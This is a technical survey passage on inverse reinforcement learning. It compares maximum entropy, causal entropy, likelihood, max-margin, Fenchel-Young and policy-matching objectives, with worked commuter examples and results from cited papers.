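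Hazan and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to isolating temperature. They kept the bonus, trained a model to remove noise from small black-and-white images, and tried temperatures of 1, 0.5, 0.01 and 0. The model misclassified 2 pixels on the test images at each of the three positive temperatures, and 109 at zero. The optimiser is a more likely cause of this difference than the max-margin loss itself, because the losses at 0.01 and 0 are almost the same function. A 10 by 10 image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, so the two losses differ by at most 0.01 × 69.3 ≈ 0.7. At zero temperature, the optimiser stopped with a gap of 1.3 between its upper and lower bounds on the best loss, compared with 0.00001 at the other settings. Hazan and colleagues attribute the problem to the corners of the hard maximum, where several labellings tie. A small positive temperature may help simply because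 smooth functions are easier to minimise.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* connects the same two methods with a planning horizon instead of a temperature. Its model chooses roads with a log-sum-exp for the first H steps of a trip, then follows the single best route to the destination. An infinite horizon gives maximum entropy, while a horizon of zero gives max-margin planning only after adding the margin bonus to the reward by hand. The bonus is needed for the same reason that lowering the temperature is not enough by itself. A shorter horizon saves computation because finding a shortest path is much faster than summing over all paths.

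With a linear reward, max-margin planning predicted 42.4% of car journeys exactly, maximum entropy 45.2% and the best finite horizon 45.5%. With a reward that had a separate parameter for every road segment, the figures were 48.5%, 49.2% and 49.3%. The more detailed reward removed most of the difference between the losses and improved accuracy more than any change of loss did.

The Google Maps experiments also tuned the temperature of the maximum entropy model, over 10, 20 and 30, with no bonus. The linear model started close to a hand-designed reward and trained for a limited number of steps, so the temperature affected how concentrated the model's probabilities were at the start and how far it could move from there. Tuning the temperature would be pointless for a linear reward trained to convergence with no penalty.

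## Random environments: causal entropy, likelihood and the min-max objective

The family of losses with a temperature and a margin treats a plan as a single trajectory, which works only if the agent's choices fully determine the outcome. Suppose the commuter can drive through a level crossing or take the usual road around it, which has a reward of 0. The crossing has a reward of +2 if the barrier is up and −2 if it is down, with equal chances, and the commuter can't see the barrier before choosing. Both options have an average reward of 0, so a model with no unjustified preference should split the trips evenly.

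The 2008 model of Ziebart and colleagues does not. In a random environment, it multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of the chance events along it:

P_θ(ξ) ∝ P(chance events in ξ) · exp(θ·Φ(ξ)/η).

At η = 1, the usual road has a weight of e⁰ = 1 and the crossing has a weight of ½e² + ½e⁻² ≈ 3.76, so in the model the commuter takes the crossing on 3.76/4.76 ≈ 79% of trips. The lucky outcome contributes about 98% of the crossing's weight, so the model has the barrier up on 98% of trips through the crossing, although the commuter cannot raise it.

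Lowering η makes this worse. Suppose the barrier is up only once in a million trips. At η = 0.1, that outcome alone has a weight of 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰ ≈ 485, so the model still gives the crossing a probability of 99.8%. As η approaches zero, the log-sum-exp approaches the score of the best possible trajectory, however small its probability. Max-margin planning compares expected returns, so it cannot be the limit of this model.

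In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) give the model a firmer basis than the heuristic argument of 2008. They start from a reference distribution q(ξ), the product of the chance probabilities along a trajectory, which gives all actions equal weight. The model is the distribution closest to q, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, among all those that match the demonstrated features. The derivation is exact, but it allows every distribution on trajectories, including those that change the odds that the barrier is down. Snoswell and colleagues suggest reading the result as a time-varying policy. In the crossing example, a driver following that policy would still find the barrier down half the time, so the policy would not reproduce the features that the model matched.

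### Entropy over choices only

Maximum causal entropy IRL, which followed in 2010, leaves chance alone and maximises the entropy of the agent's choices:

H(π) = E_π[−Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t)].

"Causal" means that each action depends only on what has already happened, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. For trajectories generated by a policy, the environment's probabilities cancel from the divergence used by Snoswell and colleagues, leaving −H(π). The two methods therefore optimise the same quantity, but the causal method considers only distributions that some policy can produce.

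The constraint is again that the model's feature expectations equal the demonstrator's. Giving it a multiplier θ turns the problem into

min_θ max_π [θ·Φ_π − θ·Φ_E + ηH(π)].

For fixed θ, the inner problem is ordinary planning with a bonus for unpredictable choices. At the last decision, the solution has the same form as for whole routes: exponential probabilities, with a log-sum-exp as the value. The decision before it treats that value as the worth of arriving there. Working backwards gives the soft Bellman recursion:

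Q_θ(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V_θ(s′)
V_θ(s) = η log Σ_a exp(Q_θ(s,a)/η)
π_θ(a|s) = exp[(Q_θ(s,a) − V_θ(s))/η].

V_θ is the soft value function. The first line takes an ordinary average over random outcomes, and the second takes a log-sum-exp over actions only. Both options at the crossing have Q = 0, so each has a probability of 50% at every temperature. In a deterministic environment the average has a single term, so the recursion gives the same answer as the sum over routes.

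Substituting the inner solution leaves the loss

J(θ;D) = V_θ(start) − θ·Φ_E,

the soft optimal value minus the demonstrated return, where V_θ(start) is an average over start states. It is convex, because V_θ(start) is a maximum over policies of functions that are linear in θ. To find its gradient, differentiate the recursion:

∇V_θ(s) = Σ_a π_θ(a|s)[φ(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) ∇V_θ(s′)].

This is the equation for the expected feature total from s onwards under π_θ. The gradient of the loss is therefore Φ_{π_θ} − Φ_E, the same difference of feature expectations as in the deterministic case.

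A margin enters one step at a time. Adding cℓ(s,a) to θ·φ(s,a) in the first line of the recursion produces the causal form of softmax-margin. The earlier bound of ηT log b on the gap between the soft and ordinary optimal values still holds, so as η approaches zero, the loss becomes

max_π [θ·Φ_π + cℓ_π] − θ·Φ_E,

which is max-margin planning, with the expected margin loss of a policy in the place of a route's margin loss.

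Choosing ℓ takes more care here than on a fixed map. If every action off the recorded path counts as an error, a commuter who follows the demonstrated policy will receive a bonus whenever the barrier behaves differently than it did in the recording. The demonstrated policy would then have to score higher than itself by a margin. Setting ℓ to zero in states the recording never reaches avoids this.

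The two models are still easy to confuse. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) defines the demonstrator as a policy that maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its actions, but then writes the probability of a trajectory as the probability of its transitions times its exponentiated reward. At the crossing, the definition gives 50%, but the formula gives 79%.

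The confusion also distorts the learned reward, and more data does not fix this. Suppose the crossing instead saves three minutes when the barrier is up and adds one minute when it is down, for an average saving of one minute. A commuter who follows the causal model at η = 1, with a weight of 0.405 per minute saved, uses the crossing on 60% of trips and saves an average of 0.6 minutes per trip. The trajectory model matches that average with a weight of only 0.043. It predicts that the commuter uses the crossing on 51% of trips and that the barrier is up on 54% of those trips, instead of the actual 50%. The learned weight on saving time is therefore about one-ninth of the commuter's true weight.

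### Likelihood and the luck term

In a deterministic environment, minimising the maximum entropy loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The causal loss is close to a likelihood too, and the soft Bellman recursion gives the exact difference. Taking the logarithm of the policy gives

η log π_θ(a|s) = θ·φ(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V_θ(s′) − V_θ(s).

Now add this up along a recorded trajectory, adding and subtracting the soft value of each state that actually came next. For a fixed start state, all the intermediate values cancel, leaving

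−η Σ_t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) = [V_θ(start) − θ·Φ(ξ)] + Σ_t δ_t,

where δ_t = V_θ(s_{t+1}) − Σ_{s′} P(s′|s_t,a_t) V_θ(s′).

The left side is η times the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrator's choices. The bracket is the causal entropy loss for one demonstration. The transition term δ_t measures luck. It is the value of the state that followed minus the value the agent could have expected.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this identity to show when the two objectives agree. They call the causal entropy problem min-max IRL, after its minimum over rewards and maximum over policies. Given the state and action, δ_t has mean zero whatever policy the demonstrator follows, so with unlimited data the two losses are equal up to the factor η. When every transition and the start state are deterministic, each δ_t is zero and the losses also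 agree on finite data. If only the start state is random, the likelihood is the min-max loss computed with the observed frequencies of start states, so it remains convex.

In other environments, chance makes the losses give different results. Suppose six of ten recorded trips use the second crossing. The learned weight on minutes saved then depends on which loss the learner minimises and on how often the barrier happened to be up.

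| Barrier up, out of 6 | Average minutes saved per trip | Weight from min-max | Weight from likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1.0 | no finite minimum | 0.41 |

The commuter makes the same choices in every row. Likelihood depends only on those choices, while min-max matches the minutes the commuter actually saved. With two lucky trips, the min-max weight implies that the commuter dislikes saving time. With four, the average recorded saving equals what a commuter would expect from using the crossing every day, so the weight grows without limit.

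Rawat and Rust give the likelihood's gradient as the demonstrated features minus the model's, and say this confirms that the entropy and likelihood approaches are equivalent. Their formula is correct with unlimited data or deterministic transitions. On a finite sample from a random environment, it is instead the gradient of the min-max objective, and following it would produce the results in the third column of the table.

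Likelihood can be much harder to optimise, although it seems clearly the better choice so far. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states, x and y, in which the agent starts in x and makes two decisions. At the first, action a leads to y, while b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second, the agent earns θ_x for choosing a in state x, θ_y for choosing a in state y, and nothing for choosing b. In the only recording, the agent chose b, landed in y and then chose a. At η = 1, the identity above splits their likelihood values as follows.

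| Weights (θ_x, θ_y) | Min-max loss | Transition term | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The negative log-likelihood is higher in the middle row than in either of the other two. Since the middle row is halfway between them, the function is not convex. The transition term causes this because it is one soft value minus an average of soft values, and a difference of convex functions need not be convex. Gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood therefore has no general guarantee of finding the best weights.

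An equivalence also holds in the other direction, for methods that copy actions without learning a reward. Any policy p that gives every action a positive probability defines a reward r(s,a) = η log p(a|s). Under this reward, the soft value is zero in every state, so the transition terms vanish and p is the soft-optimal policy. Fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is therefore the same as min-max IRL over rewards of this form, even on finite data from a random environment.

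Rawat and Rust warn about the same reward. It fits the behaviour perfectly, but it includes the values of future states in the environment where the demonstrator acted, so it can give wrong predictions when the transitions change. More generally, the policy stays the same if we add to the reward the expected value of some function h at the next state and subtract h at the current one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for a known temperature and environment, this is the only ambiguity left in the reward, apart from situations that never arise. Ordinary optimality leaves far more ambiguity, since it doesn't determine the scale of the weights or rule out the zero reward.

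### How many demonstrations it takes

The main theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour concerns rewards that are linear in bounded features, with a limit on the length of the weight vector. Let θ⋆ be the best weights for unlimited data and θ̂ the min-max estimate from n independent demonstrations. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − p,

(θ̂ − θ⋆)·H(θ̂ − θ⋆) ≤ constant × d⋆ log(1/p)/n, plus a term of order 1/n².

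H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ⋆, so an error in the weights counts more if it changes behaviour more. The effective dimension d⋆ measures the spread of the demonstrated features relative to the curvature of the loss. The divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learned ones approaches its lowest achievable value at the same 1/n rate. Earlier bounds for IRL fell as 1/√n, so reducing the excess loss tenfold took a hundred times as many demonstrations, rather than the ten times needed here.

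The theorem mainly requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction at θ⋆. The demonstrator need not follow the soft-optimal model for any reward in the class, or visit every state. If some combination of weights has no effect on behaviour, the theorem still applies after the learner removes that combination from the problem. The first level crossing shows why this removal is necessary. Its average reward is zero whatever the weight on minutes, so the soft value does not depend on that weight, and a single lucky trip would send the min-max estimate to infinity.

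Entropy supplies the curvature. The demonstrated return is linear in θ, so only the soft value can curve, and its second derivative is

H = (1/η) E[ZZᵀ].

Here Z is the sum, over a trajectory, of how much each chosen action raised the expected future features above the policy's average. Sampling error in the demonstrated features changes the slope of the loss by an amount of order 1/√n. If the loss curves upward in every direction around its minimum, the minimum moves by a distance of the same order. The excess loss grows with the square of that distance, so it is of order 1/n.

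At zero temperature the soft value becomes the ordinary optimal value, which is made of flat pieces that meet at corners. A small tilt may leave the minimum where it is or move it to a distant corner. The argument therefore does not cover the perceptron or max-margin planning, and the theorem does not include a margin bonus at any temperature. The theorem also weakens as the temperature falls, because the number of demonstrations it requires depends on inverse powers of η and of the smallest curvature. A penalty on the weights would provide curvature without entropy, but it would also pull the minimum towards zero.

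In a deterministic environment with a demonstrator who fits the model, d⋆ equals ηd, where d is the number of features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound for this case. No estimator can reduce the squared error below order ηd/n, even when given the approximate location of the true weights.

Randomness in the environment raises the effective dimension d⋆ of the min-max objective. For the commuter who uses the second crossing on 60% of trips, the curvature at η = 1 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance of the minutes saved per trip is 2.64, of which 0.24 comes from the commuter's choices and 2.4 from the barrier. The effective dimension is therefore 2.64/0.24 = 11, although there is only one feature. Likelihood has an effective dimension of 1, so for large samples min-max needs eleven times as many trips for the same precision. In more complicated problems, however, the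 likelihood objective is not convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and efficient to compute in random environments, even small ones.

This probably matters less if the aim is only to perform as well as the demonstrator. If the true reward belongs to the class, the learner's shortfall under it is at most η times the largest possible difference in entropy between policies, plus twice the sampling error in the demonstrated return under the worst reward in the class. This bound falls as 1/√n if η shrinks at that rate, and the entropy term disappears at η = 0. The reasoning is Abbeel and Ng's argument for matching features, with sampling error added. Curvature helps recover the weights or the whole distribution of trajectories, but apprenticeship learning does not need it.

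With deterministic transitions and a correct model, IRL and copying actions both have errors of order d/n, so knowing the environment does not automatically give IRL a better rate. IRL does better when a simple reward generates a complicated policy, while copying does better when the policy is simple but no reward in the class produces it. All of these results are theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say experiments are still needed to show how they carry over to practical problems.

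### The same equations in economics

Economists had the soft Bellman recursion in the 1980s, two decades before maximum causal entropy IRL. Rawat and Rust trace it to dynamic discrete choice models, which extended earlier work on one-off choices, such as how to travel to work, to sequences of decisions. The agent in these models always takes the best action rather than randomising. Its choices look random to the analyst because each action's reward, r(s,a) + ε(a), includes a shock ε(a) that the agent knows and the analyst does not. For example, a commuter may take a side street one morning because they want to buy bread there.

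The standard assumption is that shocks are independent across actions and over time and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. If the scale of this distribution is η and its mean is zero, the expected value of the best action is

E[max_a (Q(s,a) + ε(a))] = η log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/η),

and the probability that action a is best is exp(Q(s,a)/η) divided by the sum of such terms. These are the second and third lines of the soft Bellman recursion, so the two models predict the same behaviour from the same reward.

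*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states this equivalence as a theorem and specifies the normalisation. Getting exactly the same equations requires subtracting the mean of a standard Gumbel shock, about 0.577. In an infinite-horizon discounted problem, omitting this step raises every value by the same amount, so choices don't change. In an episodic problem, it adds 0.577η for every decision, which makes routes with more decisions look more attractive.

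In the economic model, the entropy bonus is the average shock of the chosen action. When the agent chooses action a, the expected shock is −η log π(a|s), and averaging this over actions gives η times the entropy of the choice. At the first level crossing, the soft value is η log 2 ≈ 0.69η, even though both options have an average reward of zero. An economist would explain the 0.69η as the benefit of being able to pick whichever option suits the day, a real benefit that the commuter would lose if the crossing closed. On the entropy interpretation, the commuter would lose only the chance to be unpredictable, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care about that. We can't tell from behaviour alone which interpretation is right, but they lead to different estimates of how much a closure harms people.

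Economists have usually maximised the likelihood, the objective that need not be convex. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm searches over reward weights in an outer loop and solves the soft Bellman recursion for each candidate in an inner loop. In 1993, Hotz and Miller proposed a method that needs less computation. It first estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data, then uses them to calculate the features expected to follow each action. With these features fixed, the scores are linear in θ, so the last step is an ordinary logistic regression, whose loss is convex. However, errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the regression.

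Aguirregabiria and Mira showed in 2002 how to arrange the calculation so that this first-step noise does not affect the precision of the weights in large samples. Their method seems to partly answer the open question about statistical and computational efficiency, at least for small problems with a correctly specified reward. But it needs enough data to estimate the choice probabilities throughout the state space, which the min-max theorem does not require.

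### Other regularisers

Entropy is only one possible bonus. Let Ω be any convex function of a policy's visitation counts μ, and subtract it from the return. The Fenchel-Young loss is then

L_Ω(r; μ_E) = max_μ [r·μ − Ω(μ)] + Ω(μ_E) − r·μ_E,

where r·μ is the return of a policy with counts μ, and the maximum is over all counts that satisfy the flow equations. It measures how far the demonstrator falls short of the best regularised return. Sakaue and colleagues note that such a loss is convex in the reward and never negative. *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making* (2025) adds that, under mild conditions on Ω, it is zero exactly when the demonstrated behaviour solves the regularised problem. Since Ω(μ_E) does not depend on the reward, the learner can leave it out of the training. For linear rewards the gradient keeps its usual form.

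Several earlier losses are special cases.

| Bonus added to the return, −Ω | Resulting loss |
|---|---|
| None | Perceptron |
| cℓ_π | Max-margin planning |
| ηH(π) | Maximum causal entropy |
| ηH(π) + cℓ_π | Softmax-margin |
| (η/2) E_π[Σ_t (1 − Σ_a π(a\|s_t)²)] | Quadratic |

The margin bonus fits because it is linear in the counts and therefore convex. However, it depends on the demonstration, so each demonstration has its own regulariser. With entropy, the complete Fenchel-Young loss is η times the divergence of the demonstrator's trajectory distribution from the model's, so it behaves like a likelihood. The quadratic bonus, like entropy, is zero for a deterministic choice and largest for an even split.

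With two actions, where the demonstrated one leads the other by g, entropy gives the demonstrated action probability 1/(1 + exp(−g/η)), which never reaches 1. The quadratic bonus gives it probability ½ + g/(2η), cut off at 0 and 1. At η = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives 62% under entropy and 75% under the quadratic bonus, and a lead of 1 gives 73% and 100%. The quadratic loss is (η − g)²/(4η) when g is between −η and η, and zero for any larger lead, so it contains a margin of η even without an added margin bonus.

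For the commuter who always takes the park road, the quadratic loss at η = 1 is zero when the side street leads the motorway by at least 1 at home and the park road leads the bridge by at least 1 at the junction. With weights (−a, −b) on kilometres and lights, these conditions are 2a − b ≥ 1 and 2b − a ≥ 1, which are the constraints of max-margin planning with the Hamming loss and c = 1. A vanishing penalty on the weights then selects a = b = 1, as before. Without a penalty, the maximum entropy loss has no minimum on these data.

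The quadratic loss also has disadvantages compared with entropy. It is flat wherever every demonstrated action has a sufficient lead, so different weights can fit equally well and the curvature argument for fast rates does not apply. It is also not a log-likelihood. If the demonstrator takes an action that trails by 3, the quadratic model assigns that action zero probability, which would make the negative log-likelihood infinite, whereas the Fenchel-Young loss is only 3, compared with 3.05 under entropy.

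The experimental evidence for quadratic regularisers comes from outside IRL. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* used one, with a coefficient of 0.1, to infer objectives from decisions about continuous quantities with a limited total. Over 100 repetitions, this approach estimated both the parameters and the decisions more accurately than traditional inverse optimisation methods, with noisy decisions and with noisy objectives. This suggests that smoothing helps with noisy data, but it does not show that a quadratic regulariser is better than entropy, because the traditional methods did not include entropy regularisation.

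Random shocks can also define a regulariser without an explicit formula. *Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems* (2025) adds random noise to the costs, finds the cheapest route for each draw, and averages the results. The average lowest cost defines a regulariser, and the gradient depends on the difference between the demonstrated route and the average of the cheapest ones. This makes it possible to train with a smooth loss using an ordinary shortest-path planner. If the noise belongs to individual roads, routes that share a road also share its shock, whereas the standard discrete choice model draws a separate shock for every action. The planner is also given all the perturbed costs before it chooses a route, while a commuter in the discrete choice model discovers the shocks one junction at a time.

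## Policy matching and other objectives on single actions

The causal entropy likelihood scores the demonstrator's choices one state at a time. Policy matching, which Neu and Szepesvári introduced in 2007, also does this, but with a different measure of error and a different model of how the demonstrator chooses. It fits the demonstrator's action probabilities, as in supervised learning, but only by adjusting a reward, so it also gives predictions for states the demonstrator never visited.

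### Squared error and its gradient

Policy matching minimises the squared difference between the learned and recorded action probabilities, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each state:

J(θ;D) = ½ Σ_s μ_E(s) Σ_a [π_θ(a|s) − π_E(a|s)]².

The model policy π_θ is a Boltzmann policy,

π_θ(a|s) = exp(Q⋆_θ(s,a)/η) / Σ_b exp(Q⋆_θ(s,b)/η),

where Q⋆_θ(s,a) is the ordinary optimal action value, the expected total reward from taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. An agent that follows this policy chooses noisily now but values each action as if all its later choices will be perfect.

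The gradient requires conditional feature expectations. Φ_θ(s,a) is the expected feature total from taking a in s and then following the optimal policy, so Q⋆_θ(s,a) = θ·Φ_θ(s,a). As with the perceptron loss, the slope of the maximum is that of the winning policy, so the gradient of Q⋆_θ(s,a) is Φ_θ(s,a). The learner can find these vectors by solving

Φ_θ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) Φ_θ(s′, best action in s′).

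This is ordinary policy evaluation, with each feature in turn playing the part of the reward. Differentiating the Boltzmann formula then gives

∇π_θ(a|s) = (1/η) π_θ(a|s) [Φ_θ(s,a) − Σ_b π_θ(b|s) Φ_θ(s,b)].

For the commuter who always uses the park road, with weights (−1, −1) and η = 1, the side street at home is worth −5 and leads to features (4, 1), while the motorway is worth −6 and has features (6, 0). The model therefore chooses the side street 73% of the time. At the junction, the park road is worth −3 and the bridge −4, so the model also chooses the park road 73% of the time. The downhill direction is 0.053 × (−2, 1) at home and 0.053 × (1, −2) at the junction, which add up to 0.053 × (−1, −1). A small step in this direction makes both weights more negative and both demonstrated actions more likely. On these data the loss has no minimum, because a Boltzmann policy never gives any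 action a probability of exactly 1.

### Kinks, redundant weights and the natural gradient

Neu and Szepesvári identified two difficulties with the map from weights to policies. One is that the map isn't smooth. With weights (−a, −b), the side street is worth −(4a + b) if the park road is the better continuation and −(3a + 3b) if the bridge is. The two values are equal at b = a/2 but have different slopes, so the probability of taking the side street has a kink there. Neu and Szepesvári proved that the change in Q⋆ is never more than a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. The kinks therefore take up no volume in the space of weights, and the gradient formula holds almost everywhere.

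The other difficulty is that some weights may be redundant. Suppose the reward has a third feature, equal to 1 on arrival at the office. Every route collects it once, so its weight has no effect on the policy. Other weights may affect the policy so weakly or so strongly that a common step size doesn't suit them. If distance is in hundreds of metres instead of kilometres, a gradient step with the same step size changes the value of a kilometre 100 times as much.

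The natural gradient measures the length of a step by how much it changes the policy. Let h′ be the matrix of derivatives of all the action probabilities with respect to the weights, and let G = h′ᵀh′. For a small step δ, the squared change in the policy is about δ·Gδ. The natural gradient is G†∇J, where the pseudo-inverse G† ignores combinations of weights that have no effect on the policy. Changing a feature's units then does not change the sequence of policies. If the demonstrator visits all states equally often, this is the Gauss-Newton method, a standard way to solve least-squares problems.

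The natural gradient also helps on plateaus. With two actions, if the demonstrated one has probability p, the slope of the squared error with respect to that action's lead is −2p(1 − p)²/η. At p = 0.01 this slope is almost zero, even though the model rarely chooses the demonstrated action. The natural gradient increases the lead by an amount proportional to η/p, which is large when p is small. It does not remove the kinks, and the loss can still have local minima.

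### The 2007 experiments

Neu and Szepesvári tested the method on 10 by 10 grids where each move succeeded 70% of the time. The true reward was a random combination of five random features, and the data were ten optimal trajectories of 100 steps each. They compared natural gradients, plain gradients and RPROP, which adapts the step size for each weight, with the max-margin version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which is different from max-margin planning. The table gives the mean squared error between the expert's policy and the optimal policy for the learned reward.

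| Features | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Abbeel and Ng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Linearly transformed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Perturbed by noise | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The transformation mixed the features with a random matrix, so the true reward was still a linear combination of the transformed features. The noise was as large as half of each feature's maximum, so the learner could generally no longer represent the true reward. Natural gradients and RPROP worked well under both changes, while plain gradients lost their advantage.

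Small differences in the table probably mean little. In theory, a linear transformation should not affect the natural gradient, so the difference between 0.0051 and 0 presumably comes from different random draws. The error measure also favours policy matching, which minimises the same quantity, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method is designed to achieve a high return. However, the scoring helps that method, because Neu and Szepesvári used the best policy it found in 100 iterations.

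Their other test was a sailing problem, in which a boat must cross a 4 by 4 lake as fast as possible while the wind changes at random. The reward had six features. Sailing straight into the wind had a true weight of −100,000, and the other five features had weights between −1 and −4. Averaged over five runs, the policy learned with natural gradients chose the wrong action in clearly fewer states than the policy learned with Abbeel and Ng's method.

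### When the problem is convex

Neu and Szepesvári later wrote that the optimisation is convex only if the demonstrator is deterministic and visits every state, in which case there is an equivalent quadratic program. Such a program is easy to construct. The recordings specify the whole policy, so the learner can compute the features that follow each action under that policy, Φ_E(s,a), without knowing the reward. It then looks for the shortest θ that satisfies

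θ·Φ_E(s,π_E(s)) ≥ θ·Φ_E(s,a) + 1 for every state s and every other action a.

However, the squared error itself is not convex even in this case. With one state, two actions and η = 1, the loss is 0.96 when the demonstrated action trails by 4, 0.78 when it trails by 2 and 0.25 when the two tie. If the loss were convex, the middle value would be at most 0.61, the average of the other two. The squared error never exceeds 1, and a function with an upper limit cannot be convex over all possible weights unless it is constant.

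If the demonstrator has not visited every state, the program may not be available either. The value of a demonstrated action can then depend on the best choice in an unrecorded state, so both sides of the inequality contain a maximum. Complete recordings avoid this problem in a deterministic environment, because a demonstrated action always leads to another recorded state.

Noisy demonstrators cause a different problem. Suppose we know only that the commuter leaves home by the side street 60% of the time. At η = 1, the weights that reproduce this exactly satisfy 2a − b = 0.41 when the park road is the better continuation and 3a − 3b = 0.41 when the bridge is. These weights form a bent line. The loss is zero on both arms of the line but positive between them, so it is not convex.

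### Changing one ingredient at a time

Policy matching fits Neu and Szepesvári's template better than projection does, because its update is actually the negative gradient of its dissimilarity. But no choice of temperature and margin turns the earlier family of losses into policy matching, which uses squared error instead of log loss, ordinary values instead of soft values, and single actions instead of whole trajectories.

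The difference is clearest as the temperature falls to zero with the weights fixed. The policy-matching loss then approaches the share of decisions on which the demonstrated action is not the best one. For the commuter with weights (−1, −0.1), that share is ½, because the side street is the best choice at home but the bridge is better than the park road at the junction. The perceptron loss is 0.8, the amount by which the bridge is better. If that amount were 0.01, the perceptron loss would be 0.01, but the policy-matching loss would still be ½.

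Replacing the squared error with log loss gives

−Σ_s μ_E(s) Σ_a π_E(a|s) log π_θ(a|s).

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is the likelihood used in Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007. Bayesian IRL combines the likelihood with a prior to get a distribution over rewards, while maximum likelihood returns a single reward. The downhill direction is

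(1/η) Σ_s μ_E(s) Σ_a [π_E(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)] Φ_θ(s,a),

which again compares demonstrated features with model features, but separately in each visited state. If the demonstrated action has a probability of 1%, the log loss is about 50 times as steep as the squared error.

This change connects the objective to the earlier family, because in a deterministic environment η times the negative log-likelihood of a trip approaches the perceptron loss as η goes to zero. In this limit, each decision contributes V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s,a) to the loss, and these terms add up along the trip to the best return minus the demonstrated return.

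Ratia and colleagues compared the two losses using the same Boltzmann policy. The differences were small on two grid worlds but large on the sailing problem, where they used 5,120 expert trajectories and averaged over ten runs. Log loss matched the expert's return of −11.76, while policy matching averaged −1,630. Yet the policy learned with log loss agreed with the expert's in 94% of states, and the one learned with policy matching agreed in 91%. Most of policy matching's shortfall came from a few moves straight into the wind, so a small error in action probabilities can come with a very large loss of reward.

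A close policy match can also come from a wrong reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that, for both Boltzmann and causal entropy policies, a small squared distance between two policies never guarantees that their rewards are close. For example, weights of (−0.001, −0.001) and (0.001, 0.001) both make the commuter's choices at each fork nearly even, but they represent opposite preferences.

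The same experiments tested faster ways to compute the gradient. With log loss, solving for the conditional feature expectations took 332 seconds by repeated updates and 53 seconds by matrix inversion. The two methods solve the same equation, and away from ties a small change in the weights doesn't change the optimal policy, so the inversion is exact there. Ratia and colleagues nevertheless call it an approximation, because it ignores the effect of the weights on the optimal policy. Looking only one step ahead is an approximation, but it took 35 seconds and the learned policy still matched the expert's return.

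If we keep the log loss but replace ordinary values with soft ones, we get the causal entropy likelihood. (Soft values with squared error would give a version of policy matching without kinks.) In a deterministic environment, the causal entropy and maximum entropy likelihoods are the same, so the last difference, between single actions and whole trajectories, disappears.

| Loss | Values | Method |
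|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Ordinary | Policy matching |
| Log loss | Ordinary | Bayesian IRL likelihood |
| Log loss | Soft | Causal entropy likelihood |
| Log loss, deterministic environment | Soft | Maximum entropy IRL |

### Label bias

Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2008 that a Boltzmann policy on ordinary values can give equally good routes different probabilities. Their example has three routes with the same reward, two of which share their first road. The commuter's map has the same layout, and all three routes have equal reward when the weights are zero. At home, the Boltzmann policy gives the motorway and the side street 50% each. At the junction, it divides the side street's 50% equally between the bridge and the park road, so those routes get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each of the three routes a probability of one third.

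The direction of travel also affects the route probabilities, even when the roads and the commuter's preferences stay the same. On the way home, the motorway, bridge and park road all start at the office, so the same Boltzmann model gives each a probability of one third.

This is known as label bias, a term from work on labelling sequences. It can make the worst route the most probable. Suppose the motorway has a return of −1.2 and the other two routes have returns of −1. At η = 1, the model gives the motorway a probability of 45% and each of the better routes 27.5%.

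Ziebart and colleagues also tested the Boltzmann model on their taxi data. Its most probable route shared 77.3% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 78.8% for maximum entropy. Predicting the best route under the learned weights instead, which avoids label bias at the prediction stage, raised the figure only to 77.7%, so most of the gap must come from something else, such as the weights themselves. The average log-probability of the drivers' routes was −7.91 under the Boltzmann model and −6.85 under maximum entropy, but the comparison is not quite fair because the maximum entropy model covered only a restricted set of routes.

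Neu and Szepesvári replied that many applications don't need to reproduce the distribution over paths. A parser, for example, only has to return one good tree. Since the most probable action in each state is also the best one under the learned reward, label bias doesn't harm a learner that always takes the best action. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) gives some support for this view. On a small grid, ordinary and soft values differed greatly in size, but policies based on either produced good paths to the goal.

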